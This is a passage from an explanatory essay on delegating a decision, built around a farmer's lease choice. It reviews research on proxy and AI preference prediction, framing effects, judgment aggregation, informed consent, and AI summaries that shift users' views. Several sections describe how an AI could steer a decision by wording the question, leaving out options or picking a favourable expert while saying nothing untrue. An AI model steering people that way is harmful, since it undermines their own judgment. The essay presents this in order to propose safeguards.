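Later evidence on whether talking helps is mixed. Clayton and colleagues' review includes a 1998 study by Sulmasy and colleagues of 300 pairs. The odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high for pairs who had discussed end-of-life care in detail. If proxies who hadn't had that conversation were right 60% of the time, those who had would be right 74% of the time. But families who talk in detail may differ from other families in ways that make prediction easier. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites two randomised trials as evidence that prior conversations don't improve predictions.

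One reason may be that the conversations are vague or people remember them differently. In a 2017 study of 350 pairs, patients and proxies agreed on average only 75% of the time about whether they had taken particular steps to plan ahead. More specific conversations may work better. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, proxies who listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher made better predictions than those who didn't. Ana's sister would probably learn more from hearing Ana think aloud about this lease than from years of general talk about the farm.

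### Proxies who answer for themselves

A proxy who doesn't fully know another person's wishes may fill the gaps with her own preferences. In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (2001), Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues found that proxies' predictions were closer to the proxies' own wishes than to those of the people they were answering for.

Proxies who project their own preferences can still score well, because people often want the same things. Suppose 80% of people would accept a treatment. A stranger who gave her own preference as the patient's would be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, and someone who always predicted "yes" would be right 80% of the time. A proxy who scores 68% could therefore know nothing about the patient, so comparing that score with a coin toss exaggerates how good it is.

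Proxies also misjudge how strongly people feel. Clayton and colleagues reviewed a 2009 study of 267 pairs, in which family members generally knew which values mattered to a person with cognitive impairment but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. A 2019 study found that proxies underestimated how much people cared about not being a burden and about who helped with their care.

That kind of error matters for Ana because v is a matter of degree. Her sister may know that Ana cares about keeping the land but value the lease at 3 when Ana would value it at 6. At a 60% chance of failure, continuing to farm is worth 4, so her sister would tell the AI to turn down a lease that Ana should sign.

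### Predicting from what most people want

If proxies partly rely on what people generally want, a statistical rule might use that information better. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a simple one in 2007, using surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she will refuse it otherwise.

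The researchers tested the rule on the scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough information. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the proxies on the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the proxies scored well above 68%. The researchers also had to decide how the rule should treat vague descriptions, such as an "unlikely" recovery. Still, the rule did about as well as the proxies without using any information about the individual patient, including age.

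The rule and the relatives were equally accurate on average, but they may have been right about different patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients want a treatment. A rule that always predicts "yes" gets those 80 right and is wrong about all 20 who would refuse. Relatives would also get 80 right if they recognised 12 of the 20 refusals and misjudged 12 of the other 80 patients. They would be more useful than the rule to a patient with unusual wishes, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood.

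In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would start with a large survey of people's backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and of what they would want in various medical situations. For an incapacitated patient, a statistical model would use similar people's answers to estimate the probability that she would want the treatment.

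*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working test with machine learning. The researchers used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer data about personal preferences. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, with the best reaching 70.6%.

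*Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that 65.2% of people in another sample from the same Swiss survey wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model was only about five points more accurate than that.

Only 9.3% of the people in that other sample knew a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to leave hospital after being resuscitated outside one, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A perfectly accurate predictor of people's wishes would reproduce wishes based partly on this mistake. Similarly, a model that learned Ana's wishes from messages she wrote before the flood forecast might predict that she would refuse the lease, because she then expected the fields to stay dry.

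Developers therefore have to decide which answer to aim for. On a blog run by BMJ, the medical publisher, a team planning a resuscitation tool listed several that can all differ for the same patient, including the instruction on the patient's record, the instruction she would have wanted, and the decision she would probably have reached with her doctor.

### Training a model on the patient's own words

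In the personalised version that Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers would further train an existing language model on a patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and transcribed conversations with doctors. They could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times. The patient could also answer questions or make a series of trade-offs designed to reveal her values. After she lost capacity, doctors could ask the model which treatment she would want, how strongly she would want it and how much say she would give her family.

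The evidence for the proposal came mostly from models that imitated a writer's style and arguments. One, trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, gave answers to new questions that closely resembled his own. But imitating how someone argues in print is a different task from predicting what they would choose in hospital.

Two years later the proposal remained largely untested. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they haven't finished or formally tested their own prototype. They cite the Swiss models as an encouraging early result from a different method. They acknowledge that language models can change their answers when someone rewords a question, and point out that people do too.

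Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the idea fails whether or not the patient left evidence of her wishes. If she did, her family and doctors can read it directly, with more of its context than a model would preserve. If she didn't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what people in general want. The first half of this argument is weaker if the evidence is hints scattered across thousands of emails that nobody has time to read. But an AI could search those emails and show the family the relevant passages, without speaking for the patient.

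When Belanger (2025) interviewed researchers in the field for *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, hospitals weren't using either kind of predictor. One of the researchers, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, was planning to test models at a Seattle hospital and hoped they would be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives were in the 2006 review.

### How well language models imitate particular people

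Outside medicine, researchers have tested language models on a much wider range of personal opinions. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The model then answered a long social survey as that person. The participants took the survey themselves and repeated it two weeks later.

In this experiment, the models matched people's original answers about 69% of the time, while people matched their own answers about 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Earp and colleagues cite the experiment as showing an accuracy of about 85%, close to people's own consistency, but the 85% is the ratio of those two figures. Models that had only demographic facts reached about 71% on the same relative scale, so the interviews helped, though much of the score didn't depend on them.

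*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), a larger set of tests by Peng, Toubia and colleagues, had less encouraging results. They built models of individual Americans from extensive earlier survey data, then compared the models' answers with the real people's on 164 measures across 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their model's was only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the models capture how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a specific person's exact answer. When most people answer alike, a model can agree with them often even if the correlation is low.

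People's own inconsistency limits how accurately any proxy can predict their answers. Suppose Ana has a settled view on each of a set of yes-or-no questions but gives the opposite answer by mistake about 10.6% of the time. She would then repeat her own answer about 81% of the time (0.894² + 0.106² ≈ 0.81). A proxy who knew her settled views perfectly would match any one set of her answers about 89% of the time, so a very good proxy could predict her answers better than she repeats them. But if she had no settled views and answered at random, nobody could expect to do better than 50%.

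Preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of end-of-life wishes in which roughly 30% of patients changed their minds unpredictably. A proxy who remembered an old answer perfectly would be right about the current one only about 70% of the time. A proxy's accuracy in a test may therefore overstate how accurate she would be years later. Changing preferences don't explain the 68% accuracy in the 2006 review, though, because those proxies were predicting answers the patients gave for the same study.

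### Asking an expert on ethics

Ana could instead consult someone who thinks about values professionally. This expert wouldn't know her as well as her sister does, but might be less easily swayed by how a question is presented. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers have this advantage.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) reports an experiment in which philosophers, other academics and people outside universities judged pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one well-known pair, the first case involves saving five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, and the second involves saving them by pushing someone in front of it. People's judgments of one case depended on whether they had seen the other first, and the effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order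 also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

The 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, added a test of wording. One version described how many people a programme would save, and another described the same outcome by how many would die. Philosophers were as susceptible to both order and wording as other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case didn't help. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already held a stable opinion, did no better.

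These results cover a few types of dilemma, and a consistent verdict can still be wrong. A philosopher might still notice a promise or an obligation that Ana had overlooked. But if the philosopher's verdict depends on whether somebody mentions the land or the farming first, consulting the philosopher does little to protect Ana's own judgment from the same influence.

People seem willing to take moral advice from AI. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues had Americans compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the AI's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how the advice came across to readers, who had no correct answers to check it against. An adviser could get high ratings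 for a clear, sympathetic style even if following the advice would turn out badly.

### Who should decide whether to use a predictor

Most patients seem to like the idea of a predictor. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want one to inform their care if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% were opposed. German anaesthetists and internists expressed significant concerns in a separate survey.

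Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else within the past three years. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made proxies more accurate. One hoped it would reassure proxies that they were "not alone in this mess". According to the abstract, the other five objected because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. In the detailed results, only two gave this reason, while others worried about bias or about whether anyone would know enough about the patient to use the tool.

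Of the 26 proxies, 24 said the proxy should decide whether to use the predictor. Earlier research had found that most patients care more about accurate predictions than about sparing their families stress, so a patient might want a predictor that her proxy refuses to consult. Some proxies said they didn't need one because they already knew what the patient wanted, but relatives who have known a patient for decades often predict wrongly.

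Ana can avoid this conflict because she can say what role she wants her sister or a predictor to have. For instance, she might let her sister suggest things to think about but not answer the AI. That wouldn't settle whether her sister's suggestions were any good.

### Testing proxies on people who haven't decided

All these accuracy figures come from comparing a prediction with an answer somebody has given, and Ana hasn't formed hers. A proxy who accurately predicts the wishes a person already has might still misjudge what she will want after thinking about an unfamiliar choice.

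Medicine has a similar difficulty. Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor whom Belanger interviewed, points out that hospitals would most want a predictor for patients who can't communicate and have no relatives to consult. Nobody can check whether its predictions about these patients are right. Asking patients who recover doesn't fully solve this, because surviving a treatment can change what they think of it. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that if people predict their own future wishes badly, a model trained and scored on those predictions could look accurate while repeating their mistakes.

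Like the proposed test of debate on value questions, a fair test of proxies would recruit people facing a real choice they haven't yet made. Researchers would first ask each person which option she favours and whether she has a settled view. They would then collect predictions from a relative, a population-based predictor and a personalised model, including estimates of how much each option is worth to her. The researchers would keep these predictions secret, since a person who heard that her sister expected her to keep farming might do so for that reason.

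As in the debate test, everyone would then get the same checked facts and answer twice before acting, which would show how consistent each person was. Researchers would also score a rule that predicts the most common answer for everyone, because a proxy who can't beat that rule adds nothing on average. They should report separately how well each proxy predicted unusual choices, since the rule always gets those wrong.

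Suppose relatives are right 75% of the time, the common answer is right 68% of the time, and only one of the two is right in a quarter of cases. A study would need about 400 people to detect the difference reliably. For a question like Ana's, it would need 400 people who said at the start that they didn't know what they wanted, because relatives might beat the common answer only among people who had already made up their minds. In that case, Ana's AI would have no good reason to treat her sister's guess as Ana's own answer.

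## Who words the question, and does the person understand the answer?

Suppose Ana's AI asks a panel of three people about her lease. Even if all three reason perfectly well, their decision can depend on how the AI words the question.

### One panel, two answers

The AI tells the panel that the lease is right for Ana only if the wet fields will fail and she cares more about keeping the land than about farming it. The members judge as follows.

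| | Will the fields fail? | Does Ana care more about the land? | Should she sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the AI asks whether Ana should sign, the panel says no by 2 to 1. If it asks the other two questions instead, the panel says yes to each by 2 to 1, and together those answers mean she should sign. An AI that could guess how the members leaned could get either result without saying anything untrue.

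Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, because it was first noticed in courts where several judges sit together. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of the three conditions for buying it has majority support: the danger is serious, the device would work, and they can bear the loss. Yet all three vote against buying it, because each doubts a different condition.

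List and Pettit proved that a different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. When a group judges two statements and also whether both are true, no rule can do all of the following:

- work for every combination of opinions, as long as each member is consistent
- count every member equally
- treat every question alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on how the members judged that question
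- always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this the first of a long list of such theorems. A group can avoid it by giving up one of the conditions. Its members could talk until their views line up, let one person decide, or vote on some questions first and derive the other answers from those results. But List and Pettit point out that members may not agree on which questions should come first.

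Ana can avoid the conflict by letting the panel judge only the fields, as suggested earlier. The second member's guess that she prefers farming would then no longer count against the lease, but the AI would still have chosen which two questions to ask.

### Which way of voting is more accurate

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the two ways of voting, assuming that both underlying questions have right answers. Suppose each of the three members is right 70% of the time on each question, independently. If Ana should sign, voting on the two questions favors signing 61% of the time, and voting on the lease itself does so 49% of the time. If only one of the two conditions holds, she shouldn't sign, but the two methods still favor signing 17% and 11% of the time, respectively.

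Voting on the separate questions is therefore better at approving a good lease and worse at stopping a bad one. Alabert and Farré proved that it is the better method overall if both mistakes matter equally. Ana might think signing a bad lease is the worse mistake, since she can't undo a 40-year lease. If the two situations above are equally likely, a single vote on the lease would serve her better once signing a bad lease is more than about 2.3 times as bad as refusing a good one.

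A larger panel can make the conflict more likely. Alabert and Farré cite a result of List's for cases where both conditions hold. If members are right more than 50% but less than about 71% of the time on each question, a growing panel becomes almost certain to say yes to both questions and no to the lease. At 70%, for example, only 49% of members would say yes to both questions (0.7 × 0.7), so a large panel would narrowly vote against the lease.

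### What the AI leaves out

The AI also chooses which options to list. If it asks whether Ana should sign the lease or carry on farming, it leaves out clearing her silted ditch first. Suppose clearing it would cut the chance of failure from 60% to 30% but take half a point off her result. Farming would then be worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, more than the 6 she would get from the lease. But a perfect decider who heard only the two listed options would choose the lease, because farming without clearing the ditch is worth only 4.

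The AI could cause the same mistake by not mentioning one of its uncertainties. Its 60% estimate might assume that nobody will clear the ditch, and a decider who doesn't know this has no reason to question it.

The AI's choice of expert can matter just as much. With the lease worth 6, Ana should sign if the chance of failure is above 40%. If a drainage engineer would put that chance at 35% and a wetland ecologist at 50%, an AI that has read their earlier reports can predict each one's answer before choosing whom to ask. Ana could ask both, or choose at random from a farming association's list.

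*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how AI suggestions can narrow what people consider. People who wrote with an AI tended to build on the ideas it offered, which influenced what felt natural to write next. The paper compares this to the way news organisations influence which topics the public thinks are important. It acknowledges that the study doesn't strictly establish cause and effect.

### How far AI wording moves people

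Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have measured how AI-written text changes people's judgments, though mostly about shopping and public issues. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that AI summaries changed the overall tone of the original text in 26% of cases. In a test with 70 people, described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the original review.

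The researchers had picked summaries that changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. Such changes seem rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only about 1% to 2% of product-review summaries changed the tone from negative to positive. The models were also mostly small or old. So the 32-point gap shows how much damage a badly distorted summary can do, not how often Ana's AI would distort a hydrologist's report. The researchers tried 18 ways to reduce the distortions and other errors, and none worked in every case.

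Reading order also matters, as speaking order may in a debate. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 Americans rate four Amazon products. Everyone read the product description, then an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. The researchers had edited real summaries to make them clearly positive or negative. On a five-point scale, the summaries moved ratings in their own direction by about 0.9 points when read before the reviews and about 0.4 when read after. Negative summaries read first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points.

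The reviews, by contrast, were similarly influential in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. If the same holds for advice about land, Ana should read the hydrologist's own report before her AI's summary of it.

The effects were smaller in a larger experiment on disputed health topics. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results. An AI summary moved attitudes towards its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with results without one. The summary affected attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, but its placement made no measurable difference to what people intended to do.

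An AI can also influence people while they write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which an assistant suggested biased completions for participants' sentences, and their attitudes moved towards its position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and few people notice this kind of influence, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If Ana's AI completes her sentences as she writes to the hydrologist, it could affect both the question and her view of the lease.

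Warning her might not help. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the writing experiments, said that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, a chatbot was less persuasive to people warned that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The chatbot was truthfully arguing for the view that most economists hold, so the warning made people less receptive to good advice.

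### Accepting an answer and understanding it

Suppose the question was worded fairly and the hydrologist answers, "60%, so sign." Ana can accept this without understanding it, just as a person can accept a moral verdict without seeing the reasons for it. If she understands it, she can also say what would change the answer. For example, she would know that she should keep farming if the chance of failure were 30%.

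Doctors face the same problem when they ask patients for consent. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed studies of what patients understood and found that they had a limited grasp of even the basic elements of consent. Patients may not realise how little they understand. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study in Romania, found a gap between how well people thought they understood a consent form and how well they did.

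People can also remember facts without being able to use them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants learned about a research project from either a video or a written form. Both groups scored about 90% on the factual questions but only about 35% on the one question that required an inference. That question may simply have been hard, but the result is still a reason not to assume that Ana understands the forecast because she can repeat the 60% figure.

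A more engaging presentation doesn't seem to improve understanding much. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* reports a randomised trial that tested 884 people's understanding. About 87% of those who only read a text scored at least 5 out of 7, and adding any of three kinds of video made no significant difference. *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video in improving the research consent process* reports a trial with young people in which the video group and the comparison group had the same average score. Almost 15% of participants didn't understand why they were signing the form.

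### Explaining it back

In the "teach-back" method, a doctor explains a treatment and asks the patient to describe it in her own words. The doctor then corrects any mistakes and asks again. This reveals misunderstandings that the patient might never notice if she only nodded.

The results are encouraging, but there are few trials. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a review, cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods seemed to work better than the alternatives, especially with feedback or teach-back. It also describes a 2017 study that linked teach-back to better memory of discharge instructions among emergency department patients, whatever their age or education. *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports better results in surgical consent too, but it had only 34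 participants and the consultations were simulated. Few doctors seem to use the method routinely. In a 2021 survey that the review cites, 17% of hospital doctors in training said they regularly asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

Ana could repeat the hydrologist's reasons accurately and still be unable to apply them. To check, the hydrologist could change one of the facts and ask what Ana would do then, or ask what would make her refuse the lease. It would be better for the hydrologist to ask than the AI, because the AI would accept an explanation that repeated its own mistakes. But teach-back can only bring Ana's understanding up to the hydrologist's, so if the hydrologist is wrong, Ana will learn the same wrong answer.

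### Whether AI explanations help

An AI could explain its recommendation at length, but that might only make Ana trust it more. Wang and colleagues mention earlier studies with mixed results. In one, manipulated AI explanations led people to make unfair decisions. In another, on predicting diabetes, people relied less on bad advice and made more accurate decisions when they got explanations together with guided reflection, but this doesn't show that explanations alone would have worked. The dermatologists described earlier were more likely to give up a correct answer when one of the AI's citations seemed to support its wrong answer.

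Even a rise in accuracy wouldn't prove that an explanation had improved someone's understanding. Suppose the AI is right on 80 questions out of 100, and Ana accepts 90% of its good recommendations and 90% of its bad ones. She rejects 8 good ones and accepts 18 bad ones, for 26 mistakes. If explanations lead her to accept 95% of each, she rejects 4 good ones and accepts 19 bad ones, for 23 mistakes. Her accuracy has risen from 74% to 77%, but her catch rate, the share of bad recommendations she rejects, has fallen from 10% to 5%.

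### Safeguards on the question and the answer

Ana could have a second AI write its own version of the question from her original instruction and the evidence. It shouldn't see the first AI's version, because it might just polish the wording. If the two versions list different options, she or the hydrologist can look into the difference. This mainly helps to reach a correct outcome. It can also help Ana make an informed judgment, because if she answers both versions and her answers conflict, she learns that her preference isn't settled.

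This safeguard is limited because two similar AIs may leave out the same option, and because better wording improves only one of the four steps in a hand-off. In the earlier example, where each step went right 90% of the time, a second AI that caught half of the badly worded questions would raise the hand-off's overall success rate only from 66% to 69%.

The decider should also be free to reject the question. A hydrologist who is asked "Will the fields become unfarmable?" could reply that it depends on whether anyone clears the ditch and on how many failed harvests Ana would put up with. This makes a correct outcome more likely, because the hydrologist can notice a missing fact or option that Ana would overlook. The hydrologist is much less likely to notice if the AI has misstated what Ana wants. A decider might also use this freedom to replace a fair question with one that suits her own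 views, so Ana should see any change before the hydrologist answers.

Asking Ana to confirm the wording mainly serves her informed judgment. She is the best person to notice that "protect the farm" has become "keep the land in the family". But the consent studies suggest that a quick "yes, that's right" is weak evidence that she has understood. She could instead turn off the AI's writing suggestions, write down what she wants to know before seeing the AI's version, and then compare the two. Comparing them wouldn't help her spot a technical mistake, such as an unrealistic assumption about rainfall.

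The blind first opinion described earlier, in which the hydrologist answers before she sees the AI's recommendation, also helps reach a correct outcome. The question mustn't give the recommendation away, so the AI should ask "How likely are these fields to fail within 15 years?" rather than "Do you agree that these fields will probably fail?" Ana should receive the hydrologist's first answer, her second answer after seeing the recommendation, and her reasons for any change.

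The AI could also withhold its recommendation until Ana has said how much the lease is worth to her. That would help her make an informed judgment, because she would think about the land and the farming before knowing which choice the AI preferred. But if she has no idea what a wetland looks like after ten years, somebody will have to describe it to her first, and that description could influence her as much as a recommendation would.
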